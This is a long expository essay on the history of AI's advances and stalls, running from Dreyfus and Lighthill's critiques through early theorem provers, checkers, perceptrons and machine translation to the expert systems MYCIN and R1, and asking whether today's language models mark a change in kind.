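# Sixty years of AI advances and stalls: is the recent leap a change in kind, or do the old gaps remain?

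## What does it mean to say that AI has leapt, or that its old gaps remain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, proving theorems, translating text or holding a conversation. John McCarthy coined the name in 1955 for a workshop held the next summer at Dartmouth College. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) described a "recurrent pattern" of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving and translation. Programs soon did simple tasks well or hard tasks badly, and hopes rose, but further work brought smaller gains. Pattern recognition, the other branch he surveyed, had been hard from the start. He added that researchers had fallen short of their own expectations,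 so the disappointment could not be blamed on outsiders asking too much too soon.

The pattern claim, as people make it today, has two parts. The first is that progress comes in waves, each ending in a stall. A wave is a period in which one family of methods produces rapid progress and draws most of the field's attention and money, and a stall begins when those methods stop yielding much on the problems that people built them for. The second part is that much the same abilities are missing at every stall. The first part could be true without the second, since a new wave might deal with everything on the old list and then stall on something nobody had thought of. Dreyfus offered two pictures of what a stall means. Progress might be like accelerating towards the speed of light, which gets harder and harder but follows one continuous line. Or it might be like climbing a tree to reach the moon,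 where the climber can truthfully report progress all the way up. He favoured the tree because he thought human thinking has ingredients that digital computers leave out.

Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the present boom to that of the 1980s, which ended in disappointment, but leaves open whether this one will collapse, deflate gently, or turn out to deserve the excitement, as the internet did. Others think the pattern has already broken. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the range of a human mind) already exist. They wrote that the newest models could handle tasks nobody had trained them for, "crossing a threshold" that earlier systems never did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of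 such claims, called this "an epic act of goal-post shifting" in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Both sides could try the same systems, and much of their disagreement is about what would count as a threshold.

### The systems and the vocabulary

A symbolic program applies hand-written rules to symbols that stand for things and facts. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the builders of such programs hoped enough structured facts and premises would add up to broad intelligence. An expert system is a symbolic program that holds a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider that disease." A separate piece of software, the inference engine, chains the rules together to reach a conclusion.

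A neural network contains no such rules. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights until the outputs are right. The perceptron, an early network of the 1950s, had 400 light sensors feeding about 1,000 units, and it produced a single output.

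A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word (or fragment of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on language models. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. During this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

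People compare such systems on benchmarks, which Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) defines as sets of specific tasks designed to assess performance. Researchers' attention is easier to measure, and their interest in large language models has clearly surged. Senator searched the proceedings of AAAI, one of the field's main conferences, for paper titles that mention these models and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

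An AI winter is a fall in funding and interest after a wave disappoints. Senator dates one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. A winter is institutional and a stall is technical, so evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that enthusiasm was cooling and asked whether a winter might follow, citing doubtful revenues, company projects stuck at the pilot stage and the cost of computing power. These reasons bear on whether investors will keep paying, but they don't show that the systems had stopped improving.

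### Four things that "a change in kind" can mean

The phrase sometimes refers to a new mechanism, meaning that the system works differently from its predecessors, as when learned weights replaced hand-written rules. This kind of change is the easiest to establish, because one only has to look at how engineers built the system, but by itself it implies nothing about what the system can do.

Another meaning of "leap" is a break in a measured trend, where performance on a fixed scale rose faster than its earlier course predicted. Showing such a break requires a scale that covers the years before and after it, and a trend line fitted to the earlier years. Some of the field's greatest optimists deny that one has happened. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay in January 2026, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how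 AI ‘will test’ humanity*, described as a warning about imminent risks. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei attributes talk of both walls and breakthroughs to public mood, and sees beneath it a "smooth, unyielding increase" in ability. He is not a neutral source, since his company sells these systems, but his position is coherent because AI could transform the world through steady improvement, without a leap.

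A leap can also mean greater breadth, with one system doing many tasks where earlier systems did one each. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, bases his whole case that AGI has arrived on this breadth. He lists landmark systems from the perceptron to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and observes that people trained each of them for a particular purpose, whereas language models turned out to be general. As recently as October 2021, IEEE Spectrum wrote that deep-learning systems (neural networks with many layers) "are built for narrow purposes" and cannot carry an ability from one task to another.

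Finally, people may mean that an old gap has closed. A gap is an ability people have that AI systems were said to lack at a stated date. This meaning bears most directly on the pattern claim and needs the most care.

Chess shows how little any one of these implies the others. In 1965 Dreyfus could report that no program played even amateur chess; the most celebrated of them had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The obstacle was combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities to search as a problem gets longer. If a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, then looking three moves ahead for each side means 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It could analyse more than 200 million positions a second, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025), and at that rate 729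 million take less than four seconds. (Five moves ahead for each side would still take over a month, so the machine could not simply try everything.)

Deep Blue closed a gap, but its mechanism was old. It searched a tree of moves and scored the positions it reached, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program had done in 1955. It also had no breadth, since it played only chess. The trend shows no break either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the ratings of the best programs on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years and came partly from new test hardware. The list covers programs on standard computers, so it excludes Deep Blue, which used special processors. But Deep Blue's victory came in the middle of a very regular climb in the ratings.

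The reverse case came later, when Google's subsidiary DeepMind introduced a new mechanism with AlphaZero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. Yet Adrien (2024) describes the rise of machine ratings as linear, and reports that on the Swedish list LC0, a neural-network engine, stood at 3,582 points and Stockfish, which he calls essentially a brute-force engine, at 3,586. On the Elo scale, a lead of *d* points gives an expected average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, so a four-point lead gives 50.6 per cent, barely better than even. The contrast is a little softer than Adrien makes it, because Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since 2020, but the ratings still don't reveal the change of method.

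Dreyfus complained that chess programs played badly, but he also held that human players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, without running through the alternatives, and only then count out moves. Deep Blue counted out moves on an enormous scale, so it closed the gap if the gap was playing well, but not if it was playing as people do. It seems better to state a gap as an ability, judge it by results, and treat how those results come about as a separate question of mechanism, because otherwise success by an unfamiliar method could never count.

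### The gaps, and how to grade them

Five gaps recur in criticism of AI. The oldest is common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and consequences that speakers take for granted and use to resolve ambiguity. If the police refused some protesters a permit because "they" feared violence, "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the protesters, though the grammar is the same. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes this example from Terry Winograd's 1972 work and points out that a translator into French has to decide who "they" are before choosing a pronoun.

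Generalisation is harder to define because the word has several meanings. Bender distinguishes between a system that works on data its developers held back from training, an algorithm that developers can train from scratch for many tasks, and a system that learns as flexibly as a person. Systems routinely do well on held-back data, which usually closely resemble the training data. The dispute is over whether they can cope with problems unlike anything in their training.

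Expert systems could not learn from experience, and Senator counts this among the reasons they failed in a changing world. Neural networks do learn, but in 2021 IEEE Spectrum noted that learning a new task usually erased what a network had learnt for the previous one, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Another gap is awareness of one's own errors. Senator describes expert systems as brittle because their results became unreliable at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. Human specialists make mistakes there too, but they will often notice that they are out of their depth and say so. The last gap is physical skill. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum called the idea of asking one of the US Army's road-clearing robots to make a cup of coffee a laughable proposition. These 2021 remarks predate the chatbots, so they serve only as a baseline for later systems.

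A gap counts as closed if systems solve both the cases critics originally raised and harder ones. It counts as narrowed if they solve only the original cases, or solve them unreliably, and as open if they do not solve them.

It is worth insisting on the original cases, even though newer tests are usually better made, because without them both critics and enthusiasts can change the question. A gap that critics redefine after every success will never close. Steinbrueck, in *Talking about ‘AI’*, recalls hearing someone say that AI is always what hasn't been achieved yet. Enthusiasts can likewise announce success on a question that nobody had asked, which is what Marcus accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of doing.

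But the original cases are not enough, because a program can pass a test without having the ability that the test was for. Dreyfus gives the early example of Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who announced a program that found "highly creative" combinations in chess endgames, as difficult as any on record. The program considered only lines in which every move gave check, which left a fraction of the relevant moves, so its success was not evidence of skill at chess in general. Language models raise a newer version of the worry, because a famous test sentence appears with its answer in textbooks and on web pages, and a model's training text may include both. Harder and unpublished cases help to distinguish the ability from memorized answers.

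### Is there one thing here with a history?

Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop already grouped together programming languages, neural networks and machine "self-improvement". Today the label covers programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, recommend films, match photographs of faces and generate text. She regards these as separate, purpose-built systems, and their common name as marketing that makes them look like one thing able to learn anything. If she is right, a history of AI's advances and stalls combines the histories of separate technologies. Steinbrueck reports a thought experiment by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, buses and spacecraft, which makes conversations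 about transport confusing. If someone there said that vehicles had recently leapt, it would be unclear which kind they meant.

A better definition will probably not help. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, surveyed current definitions and concluded that they differ more because of the philosophical assumptions behind them than because of disagreement over evidence.

We can reply by holding the task fixed and letting the technology vary. Bender's own account supports this. She describes the research field as a collection of specific problems, including image processing, text and speech processing, planning and theorem proving, each with its own community. Researchers keep working on these problems through the AI winters, often without calling the work "AI", and have tried both symbolic and statistical methods on all of them. Translating a Russian article is the same task in 1965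 and in 2026, whatever technology is used, and so is working out who "they" refers to in a sentence. Of her examples, a chess engine and a protein predictor clearly fit her claim that the systems are all separate. A single language model that translates, summarises and writes programs fits it much less clearly, even if, as she holds, such a model only manipulates the forms of language.

Still, the objection weakens the pattern claim. It is legitimate to compare results on a fixed task across the decades, but hand-written rules and neural networks both being called AI is no reason to infer that one will stall because the other did. Anyone who makes that inference must explain what the two kinds of system share that would make them fail in the same place.

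## What did the programs of 1955 to 1973 achieve, and where did they stall?

By the end of the 1950s researchers had working symbolic programs and neural networks, but by the early 1970s both lines of research had stalled. They met different obstacles, but these all grew with the size of the problem, so they were hard to foresee from small demonstrations.

### Theorems and puzzles

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". They took the theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logical axioms. The program worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem of the form "if A then B", then tried to prove A. To prove "if A then C", it could look for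 a known "if A then B" and try to prove "if B then C". It usually had several such options and chose among them with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but aren't guaranteed to work.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Most of the 14 failures occurred because the program ran out of time or storage.

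In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes, and most of that time went on reading cards and printing. It used no heuristics. Wang's *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) explains the method with theorem 2.45, which states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The program writes formulas on either side of an arrow, and a line means that if everything on the left is true, something on the right is true. It then removes the logical words one at a time by fixed rules:

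- not-(P or Q) → not-P
- → not-P, (P or Q)
- P → (P or Q)
- P → P, Q

Moving a formula across the arrow cancels its "not", and an "or" on the right becomes a comma. Once only letters remain, the line is valid if the same letter appears on both sides, as P does here. The program never has to guess the next step. Wang's program took about three seconds to prove this theorem, compared with 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist.

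Wang conceded that people would call the comparison unfair because the two approaches differed so much (the computers differed too). But Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by claiming that an automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45, and Wang had shown that they were thinking of a very bad procedure. Dreyfus reasonably used the episode against heuristics, but it fits poorly with his picture of early success followed by stagnation. On the same task, researchers went from proving 38 theorems to proving 52 in about two years. Wang's program also proved the rest of the 200 or so propositional theorems in the book's first five chapters.

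The success did not extend as far as Wang hoped. To his surprise, even the harder theorems in the next five chapters of *Principia* all belonged to a part of logic where a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a statement is a theorem. Outside that part, a search for a proof may never end, and the user has no general way to tell when it won't. *Principia* was therefore an easier test than it had looked. Another of Wang's programs generated its own propositions, tested about 14,000 of them in an hour and stored about 1,000 as non-trivial theorems. Wang was disappointed because his criteria for picking out theorems worth proving let through far too many trivial ones.

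Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), separated its problem-solving method from the subject matter of the problems. In this method, called means-ends analysis, GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action is not yet possible, GPS makes enabling it a subgoal and applies the same procedure to that subgoal. In one puzzle it solved, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The difference is that people are on the wrong bank, and a boat trip reduces it. If the boat is on the far bank, getting it back becomes a subgoal.

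The puzzle can also mislead the method, because halfway through the solution two people have to row back together, which increases the difference from the goal. The program's generality depended on people supplying the possible actions and relevant differences for each new problem. In 1962 Newell listed the difficulties of organising such programs and admitted that most were still at least partly unsolved. Dreyfus wrote three years later that he knew of no further progress on them.

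### Checkers, chess and the combinatorial explosion

Arthur Samuel's checkers program could improve with practice. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how it scored the positions a few moves ahead with a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces. The program then used a procedure called minimax to work backwards through the tree of moves, assuming that it would take the highest-scoring branch on its own turns and the opponent would take the lowest.

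Samuel's checkers program learnt in two ways. In rote learning, it stored the positions it met together with their scores. If a later three-move search ended on a stored position whose score had also come from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It also learnt by adjusting the weights in its scoring sum as it played. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play the program could beat the person who wrote it, which refutes the common claim that a computer can only be as good as its programmer.

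In Samuel's checkers program, rote learning brought slow, steady gains. Adjusting the weights brought fast gains that soon levelled off, which Samuel blamed on the list of features people had drawn up. Eight years later, his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) listed five defects of the earlier program and reported progress on four. It reported none on the fifth, the lack of an effective way to invent new features. The program had improved a good deal, but in 1965 the world champion beat it in all four games they played by post, and drew only a hurried game played in person.

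A program that could search to the end of the game would need no features at all. Samuel put the number of choices in a complete exploration of checkers at about 10⁴⁰, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second. Chess is worse. Gabel, in *Some studies in machine learning using the game of checkers*, a student's report on Samuel's work, gives an average of 35 legal moves in a chess position. If we call one player's turn a half-move, then looking four half-moves ahead gives

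35⁴ = 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 = 1,500,625 lines of play,

and looking eight half-moves ahead gives 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion. Samuel's computer could examine about 66,000 checkers positions in five minutes, which is 220 a second. At that rate the four-half-move search takes a little under two hours, and the eight-half-move search takes more than 320 years. Faster hardware helps less than one might expect, because a machine 35 times as fast gains a single half-move.

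Programmers had a remedy called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees a score of 2 and is examining another. If the first reply it checks would let the opponent hold the score to 1, it can reject the move without checking the other replies. Pruning never changes the final choice. It works best when the program examines the strongest moves first, which cuts the effective number of branches almost to its square root. A chess search of eight half-moves would then involve about three million lines instead of 2.25 trillion. But a search of sixteen half-moves would still involve about 4.5 trillion, so pruning at best roughly doubles the depth at which the explosion becomes unmanageable and does not remove it. In checkers, Samuel reduced the effective number of branches from about 6 to 2.6 with imperfect move ordering.

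### The perceptron and exclusive-or

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which he demonstrated in 1958, learnt from its errors instead of searching through possibilities. Its sensors fed a layer of intermediate units through fixed, largely random wiring, and only the weights between those units and the output changed in training. If the output was 1 when it should have been 0, the training rule lowered the weights of the active units; if it was 0 when it should have been 1, the rule raised them. In an early demonstration, a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer learnt to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty trials.

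If some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, this rule will provably find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. But for some very simple tasks, no such setting exists.

Take exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Let the inputs have weights *a* and *b*, and let the output be 1 whenever the weighted sum reaches a threshold *t*. The four possible pairs of inputs then impose four conditions:

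- both inputs 0, output 0: 0 < *t*
- only the first input 1, output 1: *a* ≥ *t*
- only the second input 1, output 1: *b* ≥ *t*
- both inputs 1, output 0: *a* + *b* < *t*

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, 2*t* is larger than *t*, so *a* + *b* must be larger than *t*, but the last condition requires it to be smaller. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so more training can't help.

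An intermediate unit can solve this problem, so the problem alone is a weak objection to Rosenblatt's machine. If the added unit comes on only when both inputs are on and has a weight of −2, while each input has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1, the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. Popular accounts often stop at exclusive-or, but Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) dealt with the harder question of what happens when each intermediate unit receives input from only part of the picture.

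They proved that to determine parity, which is whether the number of black points in a picture is odd or even, at least one intermediate unit must take input from every point. (Exclusive-or is parity for two points.) They also proved that to determine connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece, some unit must take input from a number of points that grows without limit as the picture gets larger. These requirements are easy to meet on a tiny picture, but on a large one they defeat the purpose of the design, which was to judge the whole by adding up evidence from small parts.

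The theorems apply to networks with one layer of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with several such layers would be no better but did not prove it, and few people at the time knew a practical way to train them. Much of the interest in neural networks disappeared in the years after the book.

### Sentences

The first computer program to impress the public with language came slightly before this period. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and received English ones. Hutchins reconstructed how the system worked in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. IBM and Georgetown University had given it a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings, and six rules. Code numbers attached to the words determined which rule the machine applied. For example, the Russian preposition *o* can mean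 "about" or "of". Its code made the machine look back for one of two other codes. The word *nauka* ("science") carried the code that selected "of", so the machine translated *nauka o* as "science of".

The machine also translated *ugla* as "angle" and *uglya* as "coal", although the two words share a stem. Their endings show which word is meant, so the machine only had to look the endings up, but newspapers reported this as interpreting ambiguous input. Many of the sentences, such as "They obtain iron out of ore", were variations on a few verbs, and the organisers had chosen both the sentences and the dictionary.

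Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight and guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 items, and at that ratio 20,000 would need 480, so he was expecting the work to get easier as the vocabulary grew. But there was reason to expect it to get harder, because larger dictionaries contain more words with several meanings. A sentence of ten words with three possible translations each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised the field's first conference, came to believe that choosing among them properly takes general knowledge of the world.

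Dreyfus reports that five US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on translation research in the ten years after 1954. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), working under the National Academy of Sciences, reported on the results. It concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also found no shortage of human translators and saw no prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended funding linguistics research and tools to help human translators. The committee reprinted some sentences from the 1954 demonstration and judged early results on such simple, selected text deceptively encouraging, because machines had translated general scientific text so badly.

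American support for machine translation largely ended, so the field entered its winter several years before the rest of AI did. Some progress continued here too, and in 1970 the US Air Force began using a system called Systran to get rough translations from Russian. These were useful to readers who wanted the gist, but they fell short of the high quality that researchers had promised.

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, could hold a conversation with even less machinery. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, matched the surrounding words to a pattern, and put the pieces into a prepared reply. If the user typed "I am" and then any other words, it might reply "How long have you been" and repeat those words. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or returned to something the user had said earlier. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a shrewd choice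 because a therapist can ask about the most ordinary thing without seeming ignorant. Some users confided in it, to Weizenbaum's dismay. ELIZA demonstrated how readily people credit a machine with understanding, but it contained no facts, so there was little to build on.

### Why the blocks world was misleading

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970, was far more substantial. It conversed about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and carried out commands with a simulated arm. If someone told it to pick up a block with another block on top, it first found somewhere to put the upper one. It asked for clarification when a command was ambiguous and could answer questions about what it had done. Winograd combined grammatical analysis with a reasoning program that could consult a complete record of the table.

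The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on a block and has to go into the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid has to go on top of it. SHRDLU could resolve such ambiguities by checking where everything was. This is real but limited understanding, since the program used facts about the situation to interpret the words. But the method works only if the program has a record of all the relevant facts that is short enough to search.

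Such miniature settings, or toy domains, hide the combinatorial explosion because they contain so few objects. If all that matters is which block rests on which, five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways and ten blocks in 58,941,091. A program that works by trying things out will look intelligent with five blocks but may be hopeless with ten, even though the world is no more complicated in kind. In a toy domain the programmer also decides in advance what exists and what each word can mean, which is much of the work of speaking ordinary language.

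Researchers had good reasons to start with simplified problems. Samuel chose a game because it removed complications of detail, and simplified cases have served other sciences well. The mistake was to assume that methods that worked on toy problems would extend to real ones. SHRDLU had revived hopes for the whole field, enough that the mathematician James Lighthill added a postscript about it to *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1972). He admired the program but pointed out that a large computer running very sophisticated software was only just enough for a slow conversation about a table top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to block any extension to a much wider subject.

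### Lighthill and his critics

Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities, had asked him for an outsider's view, and he formed one in two months of reading and correspondence. The council published his survey in 1973, with comments by people in the field.

Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, was work meant to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or translating. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system in animals and people. Category B was "building robots", which he also called the "bridge" between the other two. He used "robot" for any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so programs for games and puzzles counted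 as well as machines with cameras and arms. He thought work in category B had to be justified by what it contributed to A and C, and that without B, AI was not a single field.

He judged that A and C had produced respectable work but much less than their practitioners had hoped, and that B had largely failed. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and handwriting recognition seemed out of reach. He cited the 1966 review of translation and said that nothing since had changed its conclusion. He singled out one general cause, the failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He argued that programs succeeded only when people had put a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem into them, and that general-purpose programs remained as remote as ever. He expected the field to split up and its parts to join the disciplines they served.

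He also gave chess as a disappointment, because the best programs had reached only the standard of an experienced amateur. That was still better than the programs Dreyfus had surveyed in 1965. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt and colleagues at MIT, was competing against people in tournaments. Expectations had been too high, but chess programs kept improving throughout the period when critics described them as stuck.

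John McCarthy replied in 1974. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* objects mainly to Lighthill's three categories, which left no place for the study of how information and problem solving are structured, regardless of who or what solves the problem. McCarthy regarded this study as the central work of the field. He argued that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, and that researchers can investigate this requirement without building a product or modelling a brain. If he is right, Lighthill judged much of category B by aims that its researchers did not have.

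McCarthy also rejected Lighthill's comparison with an automatic landing system for aircraft, which Lighthill had praised as a success of conventional engineering. McCarthy pointed out that such a system has radio signals to guide it and a clear, straight runway. Finding and landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it would take AI, which was not nearly ready for such problems. His point is sound, but it defends only the choice of problem.

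McCarthy and Lighthill disagreed less about the combinatorial explosion than it seemed. McCarthy insisted that researchers had known of it from the beginning and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Samuel's work supports this claim, since Samuel had calculated the size of the checkers tree in 1959. But researchers had not overcome the explosion, and McCarthy admitted that some people had been too optimistic, for a time, about general methods for theorem proving. He also thought that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published mistaken predictions. He called the field "only moderately successful" so far.

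Donald Michie, who led machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh, contributed a reply to the 1973 volume and debated Lighthill on television that year, with McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on his side. He could point to his own group's robot, which people could teach to assemble a toy car from a jumbled heap of parts. Though the car was only a toy, the robot was awkward for Lighthill because it was category B work and its task resembled factory assembly, one of the areas of automation he thought most promising. Lighthill had made no costed recommendations, but British support for AI shrank after his report.

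Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed more deeply about the need for detailed knowledge. Lighthill saw that need as a defeat, because it meant that the intelligence in a successful program came from the people who wrote it. McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed how difficult it was to represent knowledge in a computer at all, a problem that was the subject of much of the field's research and many of its quarrels. Both men praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the possible structures of a chemical compound from mass-spectrometer readings. Lighthill attributed its success to an extremely careful study of how those readings relate to chemical structure, and McCarthy counted it among the few practical applications that had been specifically AI from the start.

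## Why did expert systems flourish and then fail in the 1980s?

DENDRAL, the chemistry program that both Lighthill and McCarthy praised, came from Stanford University. Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues there concluded from it that a program's power comes more from its knowledge than from how it searches. Lighthill had complained that programs succeeded only when people put detailed knowledge into them, and the Stanford group proposed to do that, one specialism at a time. This also promised a way round the combinatorial explosion, because a program with enough knowledge to choose its next step has little to search. Companies took up the idea quickly, and Senator cites estimates of around a billion dollars of investment in 1985 alone.

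### How MYCIN reached a prescription

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It stored its knowledge as production rules, which *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes as patterns joined to actions. The program compares a rule's pattern with its database of facts and, if they match, carries out the action on whatever matched.

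Here are three simplified rules in MYCIN's manner, with invented numbers for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion:

- If the organism is staphylococcus, choose from the drugs that work against staphylococcus.
- If the organism is Gram-positive (it keeps a certain violet dye), round, and grows in clumps, it is staphylococcus (0.7).
- If the infection entered through a skin wound, the organism is staphylococcus (0.4).

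MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goal. To use the drug rule it has to identify the organism, so it turns to the two rules that could do so. No rule here works out the result of the dye test, so the program asks the doctor. Suppose the doctor is certain about the dye, the shape and the wound, but gives the clumps only 0.8. MYCIN takes the least certain condition and multiplies it by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The wound adds 0.4 of the remaining doubt:

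0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736.

That is enough for the drug rule to apply. The numbers are degrees of confidence, not probabilities. A doctor could ask for the chain of rules that led to the advice.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blind comparison of MYCIN with doctors. They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, five from infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, and one each from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing their source, so MYCIN and each of the doctors received 80 ratings. The judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 52 times (65 per cent), compared with 50 times for the best faculty member, 34 for the worst and 24 for the student.

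A lead of two verdicts in 80 is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, and ten cases of one disease are a narrow sample. But the result supports McCarthy's summary that MYCIN was on a par with experts and better than students and practising physicians when they all worked in the same way. Even so, MYCIN never went into routine use.

### R1 at Digital Equipment

The program that convinced industry did the much duller job of checking and completing computer orders. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer manufacturer, let customers choose from hundreds of components, so nearly every order was unique. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined incompatible parts, and Digital had failed several times to automate the checking with conventional software. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on the problem in December 1978. His program,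 R1, which Digital called XCON, completed each order and produced diagrams showing how the components, about 90 in a typical system, fitted together.

R1 reasoned forwards from the facts of the order. It found a rule whose conditions they satisfied, applied it, and repeated this with the changed facts. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways forward at each, so an exhaustive search would have covered about 3¹⁰⁰⁰ paths. R1 replaced this search with knowledge, in line with Feigenbaum's lesson. According to McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, the rules contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable step every time, so the program could configure a system without undoing a choice.

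McDermott wrote the first version of R1, with about 250 rules, in three months. He guessed from its mistakes that it had half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had 750 rules, because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Digital then tested R1 on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the output and found 12 mistakes, only two of them at the level of detail Digital's own staff worked at. The experts were impressed, and the company used R1 in manufacturing from January 1980.

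From May to December 1980, the people supervising R1 reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders, although Digital had expected it to get at least 90 per cent right. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes, and two of these, errors in the data typed in and misunderstandings by the person reporting, were not R1's fault. Faults in its rules or component descriptions therefore affected about 24 per cent of orders, much the same rate as in the test. Performance improved as staff corrected the faults. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and puts the saving at 25 million dollars a year.

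McDermott acknowledged that he had been lucky to choose a task that was large enough to be interesting but still small enough to finish. He had nearly started with an older family of Digital machines, which had more than ten times as many components and looser constraints. If he had, he thought, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

### What MYCIN did not know

In a 1984 lecture, at the height of the boom, McCarthy called expert systems brittle. They were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned, he said, and they usually could not detect when a problem was outside their limits.

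McCarthy's best example was cholera. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that the drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. Cholera kills through dehydration, so the urgent treatment is to replace fluids. MYCIN's recommendation looked just like its good ones, with no sign that the case was beyond the program's competence.

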